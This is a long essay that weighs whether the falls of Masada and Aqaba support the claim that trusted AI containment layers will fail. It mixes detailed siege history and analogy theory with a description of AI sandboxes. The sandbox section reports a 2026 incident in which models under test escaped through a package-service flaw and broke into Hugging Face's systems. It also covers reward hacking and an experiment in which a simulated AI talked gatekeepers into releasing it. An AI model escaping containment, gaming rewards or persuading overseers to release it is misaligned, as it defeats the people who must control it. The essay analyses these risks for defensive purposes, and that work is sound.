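# Defences Thought Impregnable: Masada, Aqaba and the Containment of AI Systems

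## The argument from two captured strongholds to AI containment

In 73 or 74 CE a Roman army built a ramp up the western side of Masada, a fortress on an isolated plateau near the Dead Sea, and took it from Jewish rebels. In July 1917 Arab forces took the Ottoman port of Aqaba, at the northern tip of the Red Sea, by approaching from the desert behind it. Many people remember both as strongholds whose defenders trusted them too much, so the two cases can serve as a warning that the barriers developers put around their AI systems may fail in the same way.

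The general name for those barriers is containment, meaning measures meant to keep an AI system's actions within a chosen set of computers, networks and permissions. A containment layer is one barrier among several, such as the restrictions on network traffic or the monitoring of what the system does. Step by step, the warning runs:

1. People judged the position impossible to take.
2. Its defenders relied on that judgement and left something undone.
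3. A determined attacker took it by a means they had not expected.
4. AI containment resembles these positions in the respects that mattered.
5. So a containment layer that its developers assume to be unbreakable is likely to fail.

The first three steps are historical claims that historians can check. The word "likely" is the least supported part of the list, because none of the steps above it concerns how often strongholds fall.

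Nobody appears to have published this argument about AI, so it has no authoritative wording. The closest published argument concerns ordinary computer networks. Bruce Jackson, a retired colonel writing in Canadian Government Executive, compares the rebel commander at Masada with "Bob", a public official who is responsible for a network and does not know that an attack is coming. Jackson divides any defence into four tasks: protect, detect, react and restore. Jackson argues that too many networks depend on the first and neglect the others, although obstacles can only delay a skilled and determined opponent. This argument differs somewhat from the five steps above. By Jackson's own account, the rebels could watch the Roman camps and the ramp from their walls but lacked a useful response, so Jackson's lesson would hold even if nothing about the Roman attack surprised them.

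T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who worked with the Arab forces, called the eastern approach to Aqaba "the unguarded side", in a passage that the Swiss university EPFL reproduces on a reference page. The phrase does not establish why that side was unguarded. The reliance premise is true of Aqaba only if the Ottomans left the east open because they relied on its natural defences, but a garrison can also leave a side open because it is short of men.

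### Sandboxes and their connections

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it do work, developers connect it to a computer. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. A model that works through many such rounds towards a goal is called an agent, and the isolated computing environment in which its commands run is called a sandbox. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) after models under test got out of their sandboxes and broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The paper describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. They restrict what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect anything outside.

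Engineers build sandboxes mainly from containers and virtual machines. A container is an isolated group of programs on a shared computer. The operating system gives those programs their own files and their own view of the network and hides the rest. Containers on one machine normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can open all of them. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and runs its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor shares the real hardware among virtual machines, and a program inside one must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor to break out. Developers often run containers inside virtual machines, which adds a second barrier.

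Network isolation separately limits where programs inside a container may send data, through rules about which machines may connect to which. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a research environment of this kind, with a separate container for each run and a network boundary that the company controlled independently of the container.

The strictest form of network isolation is an air gap, where there is no connection and data crosses only when a person carries it. James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali propose something close to this for very capable models in *Guillotine* (2025), a design for a hypervisor that treats the model as malicious. An air gap still has people outside it, and earlier writers on the "AI box" worried more about them than about software. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on a recent paper about containment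 from the think tank RAND, describes an experiment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky played a superintelligent AI, tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out, and often succeeded.

An air gap makes it harder to test a model that is good at breaking into computers, though it may seem the obvious safeguard. The tests imitate real work, and real programming depends on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries. Developers could copy packages in beforehand and then disconnect the system, but they would have to guess what every task would need. OpenAI instead ran a package service, an internal server (in this case a product called Artifactory) that fetched packages from the public registries, kept copies and passed them to the sandboxes, so that no sandbox had to contact the internet directly. Some other tasks needed web pages,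 which came through a separate cache. OpenAI's technical report says these controls "balanced security and utility" as the company then understood the threat.

The models got out through a flaw in the package service, which has to accept requests from inside the sandbox and also reach the internet. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the service was the only network exit they had permission to use.

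Developers use sandboxes for training as well as for testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of action that led to high scores more frequent. Developers don't specify the actions, and the grader usually scores the result, so a route that nobody intended can score as well as the intended one, or better. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI illustrates it with a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. A model in a sandbox can therefore behave like an attacker, without any hostility towards the people who built the sandbox, if a way out leads to a better score.

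### How to assess an argument by analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, Q, so the target has Q as well, or something like it. Here the source is the pair of strongholds, the target is a trusted containment layer, and Q is that the defence fell. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and it is hard to say when it follows at all.

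Counting similarities between a fortress and an AI sandbox is not enough to justify an inference from one to the other. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. Visible differences can also be irrelevant. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The argument therefore does not fail merely because a fortress is stone and a sandbox is software.

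Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, gave the subject a useful picture in 1966. Put the source and the target in two columns. The horizontal relations are the likenesses and differences between the columns. The vertical relations run down each column, and they are the connections, usually causal, that tie one feature of a thing to another. For the strongholds the table looks like this:

| Masada and Aqaba | A trusted containment layer | Standing |
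|---|---|---|
| People judged the position impossible to take | Developers judge the layer unbreakable | Claimed likeness |
| Defenders left a precaution undone because of that judgement | Developers leave a precaution undone for the same reason | Claimed likeness |
| The attacker used an unexpected means | A model uses a flaw that nobody knew about | Claimed likeness |
| The attacker was an enemy army trying to get in | The attacker is a system that the developers trained, trying to get out | Difference |
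| The defenders faced one decisive attack | Developers can run the same test thousands of times | Difference |
| The position fell | The layer will fail | Inference |

Hesse set three requirements for a good analogical argument: the source and target must share observable similarities, the relations between features within each must be causal, and no essential feature of the source may be known to be missing from the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds all three too strict, the last because what counts as essential depends on what one is trying to infer. Paul Bartha's later account loosens these into two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. The second, potential for generalisation, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with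 no critical difference to block it.

The requirement of prior association makes the stronghold argument depend mainly on the second row of the table. The argument needs the reputation for strength to have led to neglect, and the neglect to have led to the fall. If Masada instead fell because Rome could bring more men and labour than any garrison could resist, its reputation played no part, and the lesson for AI concerns the attacker's resources. If, in addition, Aqaba fell because its defenders faced the wrong way, the two captures would support different generalisations, and citing them together would add less than it seems to. A second analogy strengthens an argument only when it supports the same conclusion through a connection that holds in both cases.

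Whether a difference is critical depends on that same connection. A fortress keeps people out and a sandbox keeps something in, so a prison would be a closer comparison. But if the argument is that people neglect defences they trust, it should apply to gaolers as well as garrisons, and the reversal does little to weaken it. Another difference came up in 2001, when Lance Spitzner compared networks to castles on a security mailing list because both sit still and can hardly strike first. Antonomasia (2001), in *Re: Castles and Security*, replied that the ancient historian Josephus describes many bold sorties from besieged Jerusalem, and that network defenders cannot easily copy them. This weakens Spitzner's comparison but has little bearing on an argument about complacency.

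Repetition may matter more. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* observes that a hidden pit protects a fort far better against a first attack than against later ones, because the attackers learn where it is. A defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance is therefore less useful against thousands of attempts, which supports the pessimist's case. But repetition also lets developers watch thousands of attempts and repair the weaknesses they reveal, which no garrison could do.

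The premise of resemblance also assumes that somebody thought the sandbox unbreakable. In its first statement on the 2026 incident, OpenAI (2026) called its test environment "highly isolated", which is confident but does not claim that nothing could get out. The company also speaks of balancing security against utility, so it knowingly accepted some risk. People may still have been complacent, but the evidence for that would have to come from what they failed to do.

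According to the encyclopedia, a clearly superior rival analogy can defeat an analogical argument. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) offers a rival by comparing Guillotine to the containment structures of nuclear power plants. Engineers build those structures on the assumption that something inside may go badly wrong, so the reactor analogy leads to a question about design margins, while Masada leads to one about overconfidence. No formula determines which analogy is better. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema, and Norton holds that the facts of each case must support the inference.

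### Possible, worth guarding against, probable

The strength of the argument depends on how much it is meant to prove. In 1785 Thomas Reid listed similarities between the Earth and the other planets and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think those planets inhabited. The logician Susan Stebbing found this suggestive because Reid's conclusion was so modest. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. The stronghold argument has three possible conclusions.

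The weakest conclusion is that a trusted layer can fail. One example of a trusted defence failing is enough to make this plausible, and the 2026 incident showed directly that AI sandboxes can fail, so the fortresses now only illustrate this point.

A stronger conclusion is that the possibility deserves precautions. The encyclopedia separates bare possibility from prima facie plausibility, which means that there are enough initial grounds to take an idea seriously and investigate it. Benjamin Franklin used analogy in this way in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, asked whether lightning too would be attracted by points, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Whether a precaution is justified also depends on the stakes. It is worth taking when it costs less than the loss it guards against multiplied by the reduction in the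 chance of that loss. If a breach would cost 50 million dollars and an extra barrier lowers its chance by one percentage point, the barrier is worth up to 500,000 dollars, even if a breach was always improbable. Two vivid captures can reasonably prompt a developer to do this calculation, but they provide none of the numbers for it.

The five-step argument makes a stronger claim because it ends in "likely", and estimating a probability requires counting the strongholds that held as well as those that fell. Masada and Aqaba come to mind because they fell. *Defense in Depth, Medieval Style* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, describes walls that rose nearly 30 metres from the bottom of the moat to the highest tower top. One reader commented that attackers overcame them only after a thousand years, with guns that did not exist when the walls were designed. This stronghold also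 fell eventually, but a barrier that lasted that long would be ample for a week-long test.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of getting through, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. With one layer that stops 999 attempts in 1,000, a thousand attempts give a 63 per cent chance of a breach. A second layer, equally good and independent of the first, reduces that chance to about 0.1 per cent, and it would take a million attempts to bring it back to 63 per cent. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) analyses mathematically attackers that make every attempt different or learn from their failures, and finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset very large increases in the number of attempts. An attacker's determination therefore does not by itself show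 that the attacker will eventually get in. The two-layer figures assume that the layers fail independently. If the same fault opens both, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the second layer gives no protection against that fault.

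## Masada: how strong it was thought to be and how it fell

Masada's flat summit is about 600 metres long and 300 metres across, and its eastern cliffs rise some 360 metres above the plain. The only surviving narrative of the siege is in *The Wars of the Jews* by Josephus, a Jewish commander who surrendered to the Romans early in the revolt and later wrote its history in Rome. He describes two ways up. The eastern path, called the Serpent, was so narrow that a climber had to set down one foot at a time above a chasm. The western path was easier, so Herod, the king who rebuilt the fortress in the first century BCE, put a large tower across its narrowest point.

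Herod wanted a refuge from his own subjects, who might depose him, and from Cleopatra of Egypt, who wanted his kingdom. According to Josephus, he surrounded the summit with a wall 12 cubits high (about 5.4 metres, at 45 centimetres to the cubit), cut cisterns into the rock and left the good soil on top free for crops. The storerooms held weapons for ten thousand men and enough grain, wine, oil and dates for a garrison to withstand a long siege.

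The wall was much weaker than the cliffs under it, so the fortress was safe only as long as nobody could bring a ram up to the wall. It was a casemate wall, meaning two parallel walls with rooms between them, and the outer one was only about a metre and a half thick. Roth (1995), in *The Length of the Siege of Masada*, judges that such a wall would normally survive a few hours of battering.

Josephus calls Masada "a fortress of very great strength". His strongest description comes in a speech he attributes to the rebel leader, Eleazar ben Yair, on the last night of the siege. Eleazar speaks of "the nature of this fortress which was in itself unconquerable" and laments that it has not saved the rebels. The speech is poor evidence of what they believed before the siege, because ancient historians composed speeches to suit the occasion. In this one, Eleazar takes the loss of so strong a place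 as proof that God has condemned the rebels, which follows only if no human army could have taken it unaided. Josephus also wrote under the patronage of the imperial family, and calling the fortress unconquerable flattered the Romans who took it.

They had some reason not to believe it, because they had taken Masada from a Roman garrison themselves. In 66 CE, at the start of the revolt, bands of rebels took over several of Herod's fortified palaces. They got into Masada "by treachery", as Josephus puts it without explaining the trick, and massacred the garrison. The fortress had held a century earlier, in 40–39 BCE, when Herod's family sheltered there and its defenders made a successful sortie against besiegers whom Roth describes as relatively few and ill-disciplined. Neither the treachery nor the weak siege showed how Masada would fare against a legion.

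### The siege as Josephus tells it

Flavius Silva, the Roman governor, brought the Tenth Legion and its supporting units to Masada in the winter or spring of 73 or 74. Roth puts the force at about 8,000 soldiers, 2,000 military slaves and 3,000 conscripted labourers. Josephus counts 967 people on the summit, including women and children. They belonged to the Sicarii, a rebel faction, and probably 200 to 500 of them could fight.

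Silva first built a wall around the mountain, with camps along it, so that nobody could escape. He then had to decide whether to wait or attack. The desert supplied almost nothing. Roth calculates that the army needed over 16 tonnes of provisions and 26,000 litres of water a day, more than 400 donkey-loads, and the nearest adequate springs were 12 to 16 kilometres away. The people on the summit had full stores and cisterns, so a long blockade would have strained his army more than the defenders.

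Josephus says that only one place would support a siege ramp, a broad projection of rock on the west called the White Promontory. It lay behind Herod's tower on the western path, which Josephus describes as hard to take, though he does not say how the Romans got past it. He puts the promontory 300 cubits below the summit. The soldiers built a bank of earth on it 200 cubits (90 metres) high and topped it with a platform of large stones, 50 cubits high and 50 wide (22.5 metres each way), to carry the siege engines. From an iron-plated tower 60 cubits (27 metres) high, they shot at the defenders until none could show themselves on the wall. A battering ram then broke the wall down "with some difficulty".

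To withstand the ram, the rebels built a second wall behind the stone one, made of two parallel rows of timber with earth packed between them. It gave way slightly under each blow, and the blows packed the earth tighter. Silva told his men to throw burning torches at it. At first a north wind blew the flames back at the Romans, who feared for their engines, but then the wind turned and the fire burned through the whole thickness of the wall. The Romans withdrew for the night and kept a close watch. When they entered the next morning, Josephus writes, they found that all but two women and five children had died in a mass suicide. Historians have long argued over the suicide, but their argument has little bearing on how the defences failed.

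### The ramp and the breach

In 1993 the geologist Dan Gill showed that most of the ramp at Masada was there before the Romans came, though visitors naturally credit all of it to them. A fault runs along the western side of Masada, and Gill traced the same rock formation on both sides of it, in the mountain and in the spur beneath the ramp. Gill writes in a caption published by the Biblical Archaeology Society that the natural ridge meets the cliff about 43 feet (13 metres) below the top, whereas a quick reading of Josephus suggests 450 feet.

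Some archaeologists resisted the finding at first. *Huge Ramp at Masada Built Upon Rock, Researcher Says*, in the Deseret News, reported the discovery along with an Israeli archaeologist's objection. In the notes to the Biblical Archaeology Society's *It's a Natural*, Gill names two archaeologists who still held the older view, and acknowledges that a German general, Adolf Lammerer, had reached much the same result from a survey in 1932. Scholars who disagree about much else at Masada now accept that the ramp rests on a natural spur, but they argue about what the Romans put on top of it.

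Haim Goldfus and colleagues argued in 2016 that the Romans never finished the siege ramp. They found no signs of serious erosion or earthquake damage on it, and concluded that it looks almost as it did when the soldiers left. Its top is now only about one metre wide, too narrow for a ram or a siege tower, and the stone platform that Josephus describes is missing. The historian Steve Mason used earlier work by two members of the team to propose a different ending, in which Silva offered terms, the rebels accepted them, and work on the ramp stopped.

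Davies and Magness (2017), in *Recovering Josephus*, accept the geological data but reject the conclusion. Nineteenth-century travellers recorded stone blocks near the top of the ramp, and large rocks now cover its lower slopes. An earthquake in 1927 may have thrown down the last of the platform. They also point out that the spur is at least 18 metres wide at the top, while a Roman siege tower that Caesar described measured about 9 metres a side. This last argument is weakened by Goldfus and colleagues' measurement of the Roman fill at the top, which was 5.5 metres wide at its base. The Romans had at least 18 metres of room but may not have built on all of it.

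The finds on the summit are better evidence. All the ballista stones (balls shot from Roman catapults) that the excavator Yigael Yadin recovered came from the north-western part of the site, which faces the ramp. Most were small, the kind gunners used to keep defenders under cover while a ram battered the wall. Davies and Magness argue that the Romans could not have aimed such light catapults effectively from the foot of the ramp, and so must have placed them higher up. The fortress wall is also missing exactly where the ramp meets it. Goldfus and a colleague suggested that Byzantine monks took the stone for building, but the monks had other ruins closer by.

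Yadin found no trace of the timber wall in the 1960s, partly because a service cable car stood in the way. Ehud Netzer, who worked on the final publication of Yadin's dig, noticed that only about a tenth of the site's buildings had burned, and that the burnt rooms lay scattered among unburnt ones. In a chapter of the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Masada* (2014), he suggests that the rebels had already stripped the roof timbers from more than 90 per cent of the rooms, so the fire could not spread. That would have given them about 4,000 beams of 13 feet, enough for a barrier some 70 to 80 feet long and 60 feet thick. Later digging fits this explanation. In a Biblical Archaeology Society entry also titled *Masada*, Netzer and Guy Stiebel report that the rebels had apparently dismantled most of the tower facing the ramp and the room next to it for the new wall, and that the surviving wall tops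 there show signs of a violent fire.

In a more recent challenge, *From Where Did the Romans Breach into Masada?*, Hadas (2023) argues that the ramp was a decoy and that soldiers climbed a southern path and broke through the wooden door of the Southern Gate. He found the ramp so steep that he often could not stand upright on it, and he estimates that the Roman layer is only a metre thick. His most interesting evidence is Camp G, opposite the southern end of the fortress. The Romans built it in the shape of a keyhole on a 34 per cent slope, although there was flatter ground 50 metres away. Hadas infers that they wanted troops in position for a sudden climb.

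Hadas also calls the south the natural place to attack because the climb there is only 120 metres, against about 170 in the west. But the western figure depends on where the climb is measured from, and Roth puts it at 75 metres from the neighbouring plateau, with a gentle slope most of the way. Hadas also has to treat the bombardment of the north-west as a diversion, and his account does not fit well with the burnt wall at the head of the ramp. Camp G shows at most that Silva prepared for a southern attack, and the evidence for a western breach remains much stronger.

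### How long it took

Older books say the siege lasted anywhere from four months to three years. Roth estimated its length from the work it required, using a basic rate of one cubic metre of material per soldier per day. That rate agrees with a 1960 experiment in which student volunteers built a copy of a prehistoric earthwork with picks, shovels and buckets. For the ramp, he used Lammerer's reconstruction, 150 metres long and 25 wide, and assumed 2,400 men worked on it, the most that could fit. He estimated that the siege took 47 days, with a likely minimum of four weeks and a maximum of nine.

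In 2024 a team that included Stiebel and Hai Ashkenazi tested part of this with better measurements. Tel Aviv University's *Crushing the Longtime Myth of Masada* explains that they surveyed the siege works with drones and built a three-dimensional model from the images. They estimated the volume of the encircling wall and camps at about 26,700 cubic metres. They thought Roth's rate was too fast for stone and allowed two to three man-days per cubic metre, so 5,000 men would have needed 11 to 16 days. As a check, they scaled down from the siege wall at Jerusalem, which a force five times larger had built in three days, and got an estimate of nine days. None of these figures includes the ramp.

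| Stage | Roth's estimate | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 7 days | Work may have begun before the main army arrived |
| Encircling wall and camps | 5 days | 11 to 16 days at the 2024 team's rate |
| Digging and gathering material | 9 days | Could overlap with building |
| Ramp | 16 days | About 31 days if its volume was twice as large; much less if Hadas is right |
| Stone platform | 5 days | None if the Romans never built it |
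| Battering and burning | 5 days | None if they broke in from the south |

Roth seems to have made an error in his figure for the ramp. He takes 20 metres as its average thickness and then halves the volume because a ramp is a wedge, although an average already allows for the thin ends. Without the halving, the ramp would take about 31 days to build. With that correction and the slower rate for the wall, the siege lasts about ten weeks, slightly more than Roth's maximum. Hadas, who leaves out the platform, the tower and the assault on the wall, estimates about three weeks. By all of these estimates, the Romans took Masada within a single season, using methods they had used several times before.

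### How far to trust Josephus

Josephus was not at Masada and finished his history by about 80 CE. Hadas suggests that he drew on army records in Rome and filled the gaps from his own experience of the siege of Jotapata, where he had commanded the defence. Archaeologists have confirmed some of his details and contradicted others. He gives the circuit of the fortress wall as seven furlongs, or about 1,300 metres if he meant the ancient stadion, and the wall measures 1,290. The Roman camps and siege wall are where he says they are. But he counts 38 towers on the fortress wall, and excavators have found about 27. He also says the Romans raised a bank 200 cubits high on the spur, which is far too high. Roth suspects that somebody measured it from the bottom of the ravine alongside.

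This record is a reason to trust Josephus on the order of events and on where things stood, but to distrust the heights he gives. It doesn't support the speeches at all. This matters because the second premise depends on what the defenders thought, and almost the only evidence for that is a speech Josephus wrote and attributed to their dead leader.

### What the defenders could have foreseen

The first premise is that people judged Masada impossible to take. Josephus certainly wanted his readers to think so. But Herod had fortified the western path with a tower, which suggests he knew that side was vulnerable, and Roth calls the western weakness apparent "even to the casual observer". A reasonable contemporary could have thought Masada impregnable to bandits, to an army short of food or to anyone who came up from the Dead Sea, but not to a legion with time to build siege works in the west.

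The third premise, that the attacker used an unexpected means, is weaker. The ramp took weeks to build, in full view from the wall above. The Romans had already raised ramps at Jotapata, Gamla and Jerusalem in the same war, and another at the fortress of Machaerus, across the Dead Sea, the year before. The rebels also acted as if they expected the attack, making arrowheads during the siege and piling up stones to roll down on the attackers. Netzer estimated that the timber wall would have taken one to two weeks to build. If that is right, the rebels must have begun it well before the ram broke through, not hastily afterwards as Josephus says.

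Even Eleazar's speech is mixed evidence that Masada's fall was a surprise. He calls the rebels' situation "beyond all our expectations", but he also tells them they are luckier than others who were "conquered unexpectedly", because they at least have time to choose how to die. Only Hadas's reconstruction, in which the rebels watch the ramp while the attack comes from the south, would give real support to the idea of surprise, and it is the least well-supported account of the breach.

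It is hard to find anything useful the defenders could have done once Silva arrived, which counts against the second premise, that they left something undone because they trusted the rock. The standard response to a ramp was a sortie to burn it. Roth starts from the highest estimate of 500 fighters and subtracts 100 to guard the long wall in shifts and 100 to watch the eastern path, where more than 3,000 Romans were camped below. That leaves at most 300 to attack 2,400 legionaries on the ramp, with another 500 Roman troops a few minutes away. Missiles would have done little against workers behind wooden screens, and the rebels probably had no artillery.

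The rebels at Masada could have surrendered. Those at Machaerus gave up before the assault began, according to Popular Archaeology's *The Siege of Masada*. Whether surrender was a better option depends on what the people at Masada wanted, and if Josephus is roughly right, they preferred death to slavery. Fleeing would have been easier before the Roman army arrived, but the Romans had already subdued the rest of the country, and it is unclear where nearly a thousand people could have gone.

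The best candidate for a precaution the rebels neglected is packing earth behind the thin wall at the head of the spur. They held Masada for about seven years and could have done this before the siege. The Roman military writer Vegetius held that a stone wall backed by 20 feet of packed earth could not be battered down. Earth was available and the work was not difficult, but the timber for such a wall came from the roofs over their families' heads, and stripping those years in advance would have been a serious hardship. No source explains why they waited, so we can only guess whether they skipped a manageable precaution because they trusted the defence, which would be complacency. Building the wall earlier might also have gained them only a few more weeks, because the Romans could have built higher or looked for another way through.

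If the rebels made a mistake, it may have been to underestimate how much effort Rome would put into removing them. They could have done so even if they judged their cliffs accurately. They held a remote rock with no obvious military value, yet Silva brought some 13,000 people into the desert to remove a few hundred fighters. In Tel Aviv University's account of the 2024 study, Stiebel lists the reason for this effort among the open questions. Some historians think Rome wanted to make an example of the last rebels, others that it wanted to protect the perfume industry at the nearby oasis of Ein Gedi. But nobody recorded what the rebels expected Rome to do, and a correct prediction would have helped them only if they had acted on it before the army arrived.

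## Aqaba: how the port was defended and how it fell

Aqaba in 1917 was little more than a village, but it was the last Red Sea port in Ottoman hands. According to Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history*, Ottoman troops there could have harassed the flank of any British army marching from Egypt towards Palestine. The British also worried about their shipping. In *Perspective*, an extract from his hostile biography of Lawrence, Aldington (1955) writes that the Ottomans launched mines from Aqaba, that a submarine might have used the port too, and that the threat raised Red Sea insurance rates from 0.5 to 2 per cent.

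The Arabs who had risen against Ottoman rule in June 1916 wanted Aqaba as a base. Their northern army, led by Feisal, a son of Sharif Hussein of Mecca, was at Wejh, hundreds of miles down the Arabian coast. The War Office's *Summary of the Hejaz Revolt* (1918) lists opening Aqaba as a supply base among the aims of the expedition that took it.

Aqaba was less useful to the Ottomans, who had no navy in the Red Sea. Their chief concern in the region was the holy city of Medina, at the southern end of a railway from Damascus. Erickson (2018), in *Wasp or Mosquito?*, finds that the Turkish official histories devote most of their account of the revolt to Medina, which had almost no military value but mattered greatly to the sultan's prestige.

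### The ground and the garrison

Aqaba stands at the head of a narrow gulf, with granite hills thousands of feet high behind it. The way inland is through a gorge called the Wadi Itm. In 1917 a road ran up the gorge to the plain of Guweira, climbed a steep escarpment and reached the plateau near a spring called Aba el Lissan. From there it crossed open country to Maan, a garrison town on the railway about 120 kilometres from the port. The desert proper lay east of Maan.

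The garrison at Aqaba was small. In *Fortress Aqaba?*, a 2024 discussion on the Great War Forum, Kotthaus translates several pages of the Turkish General Staff's 1978 history of the campaign. The history puts the garrison in May 1917 at 300 men: two companies of the 161st Infantry Regiment and one local company, probably of Bedouin. The rest of the battalion was at Maan, with another infantry company, some cavalry and a battery of mountain guns. Kotthaus also cites a German officer who counted only 20 gendarmes at Aqaba when the war began.

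The road between the two towns also had guard posts, which Lawrence describes in his war memoir, *Seven Pillars of Wisdom* (1926). A blockhouse at Fuweilah covered the top of the pass, and below it were posts at Guweira, at Kethira (on a cliff above the valley) and at Khadra, where the gorge opens about four miles from the sea.

### Why the Allies did not simply land

In July 1916 the War Committee in London ordered the occupation of Aqaba, so it evidently thought the port could be taken. By Aldington's account, the Foreign Office stopped the operation because Hussein would not allow European troops to land.

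Early in 1917 a French officer, Colonel Brémond, revived the idea. He wanted an Anglo-French brigade to land, march up the Wadi Itm and attack Maan. Lawrence told him this was technically impossible. He said the troops could take the beach, but would then be "as unfavourably placed as on a Gallipoli beach", under fire from the hills, and would lose many men forcing the passes inland. (At Gallipoli in 1915, Ottoman defenders had kept an Allied army pinned close to the shore.) Lawrence thought Arab irregulars coming down from the interior had a better chance. He later wrote that Aqaba was "naturally so strong that it could be taken only by surprise from inland".

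Lawrence had a political reason to say so. He believed that Brémond wanted European troops in Aqaba to confine the Arabs to Arabia, whereas Lawrence himself meant to bring them to Damascus. He admits that neither man told the other his real motive. Lawrence's superior, Colonel Clayton, had the opposite worry, and warned in a letter quoted in RallyPoint's *On July 6, 1917, T. E. Lawrence and the Arabs captured port* that Arab troops who occupied Aqaba might claim it afterwards. Lawrence also had to argue against a plan from his own side. The T. E. Lawrence Society records that in February 1917 people at Wejh were planning an Arab advance up the coast, which he thought useless while the Ottomans held the gorge.

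Aldington replies that the Allies had already taken Aqaba from the sea twice. A French cruiser landed men there in February 1915. In April 1916, 50 men from a British cruiser went ashore, destroyed mines and two small boats, and took 12 prisoners. The garrison fled both times, and the landing parties had no casualties. These raids prove that the beach was weakly held, but Lawrence had never denied that troops could take it. The raiders left, whereas an occupying force would have had to supply itself under the hills and fight its way up the gorge. Aqaba's strength was that gorge, which would have hindered an army moving in either direction.

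### From Wejh to the sea

Sherif Nasir, an emir from Medina, led the expedition as Feisal's representative. Most of its strength came from Auda abu Tayi, the most famous fighter of the Howeitat, the tribe whose land surrounded Maan. The two men left Wejh with Lawrence on 9 May, taking 35 camel riders as an escort and £20,000 in gold to pay recruits. They had no machine guns or artillery.

They travelled some 600 miles through the desert, far east of the railway, and into the Wadi Sirhan, a long chain of wells and camping grounds. They could use it because Nuri Shaalan, who ruled the tribes there, had a secret understanding with Feisal while remaining on good terms with the Ottomans. Nasir stayed behind to recruit tribesmen while Lawrence rode towards Damascus for almost two weeks. An extract from the historian Neil Faulkner in The Archive's *The Battle of Aqaba* describes how Lawrence blew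 up a railway bridge on the way and drew Ottoman attention north. By late June the force numbered about 500.

The Ottomans knew that an enemy was gathering in the desert. They sent 400 cavalry down the Sirhan to find it, but Nuri provided the guide, who led them by roundabout routes with hardly any water. Ottoman engineers had dynamited the wells at Bair and Jefer, on the way from the Sirhan to Maan, and the engineers at Bair had reported every source of water destroyed. But a tribesman who had been present at the demolition at Jefer thought one well was only blocked at the mouth by stones. The Arabs dug it out in an afternoon and camped there, within sight of Maan, while the garrison supposed nobody could find water in the area.

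A Howeitat clan attacked the blockhouse at Fuweilah first. The defenders drove it off, and some of them rode out and killed the old man, women and children in a nearby camp. The clansmen then cut off the riders, stormed the post and took no prisoners. Meanwhile the main force blew up ten railway bridges south of Maan, hoping that any relief column would go there.

The plan nearly failed at this point. A fresh Ottoman battalion had reached Maan that day, and its commanders sent it straight to Fuweilah. The battalion reoccupied the pass without firing a shot and camped for the night in the valley at Aba el Lissan, leaving the hills above unguarded. By dawn on 2 July the Arabs were on those hills. They fired down on the battalion all day in extreme heat, and in the evening Auda charged with 50 horsemen while 400 camel riders came down on the flank. According to the Turkish history, the fight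 was over within five minutes of the charge. Lawrence counted 300 Ottoman dead and dying, 160 prisoners and two Arab dead.

The posts below could no longer expect help. At Guweira a local sheikh, who had been waiting to see which side was stronger, handed over the 120 Ottoman soldiers there. The garrison at Kethira refused to negotiate, and the Arabs took the post during a lunar eclipse on the night of 4 July, while its soldiers were banging copper pots to save the moon. The smaller garrisons had withdrawn to Khadra, where about 300 men fired on the first flags of truce, then offered to surrender in two days if no help came from Maan. Lawrence and Nasir doubted that they could restrain their men that long and persuaded the garrison to surrender the next morning. On 6 July the Arabs rode into the ruined town of Aqaba, which Allied warships had bombarded repeatedly.

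Lawrence gives the final Arab strength as 500 of his own men and 2,000 "expectant allies". Osprey Publishing, drawing on the historian David Murphy, puts it at over 1,000. The difference may depend mostly on which tribesmen are counted, since many joined only when victory looked certain.

Ottoman losses are harder to settle. Six days after the capture, according to Hansard (1917), a minister told the House of Commons that the Turks had lost 700 killed and 600 prisoners. The number of prisoners is plausible, since Lawrence's figures for Aba el Lissan, Guweira and Khadra, plus the 50 or so men that the Turkish history places at Kethira, add up to about 630. But 700 killed is implausibly high, because Lawrence accounts for only 300 deaths at the one large fight, and a blockhouse and a few patrols could hardly account for 400 more. The Turkish history disputes the minister's figures on the grounds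 that the garrisons of Maan and Aqaba together came to five or six companies of no more than about 100 men each. That total seems too low, and probably leaves out the battalion that had just arrived.

### The guns that faced the sea

There is no good evidence that Aqaba had heavy guns that pointed out to sea and could not turn round. Arab riders gallop past such guns into the port in David Lean's film *Lawrence of Arabia* (1962), and many people now remember the fixed guns as the reason Aqaba fell.

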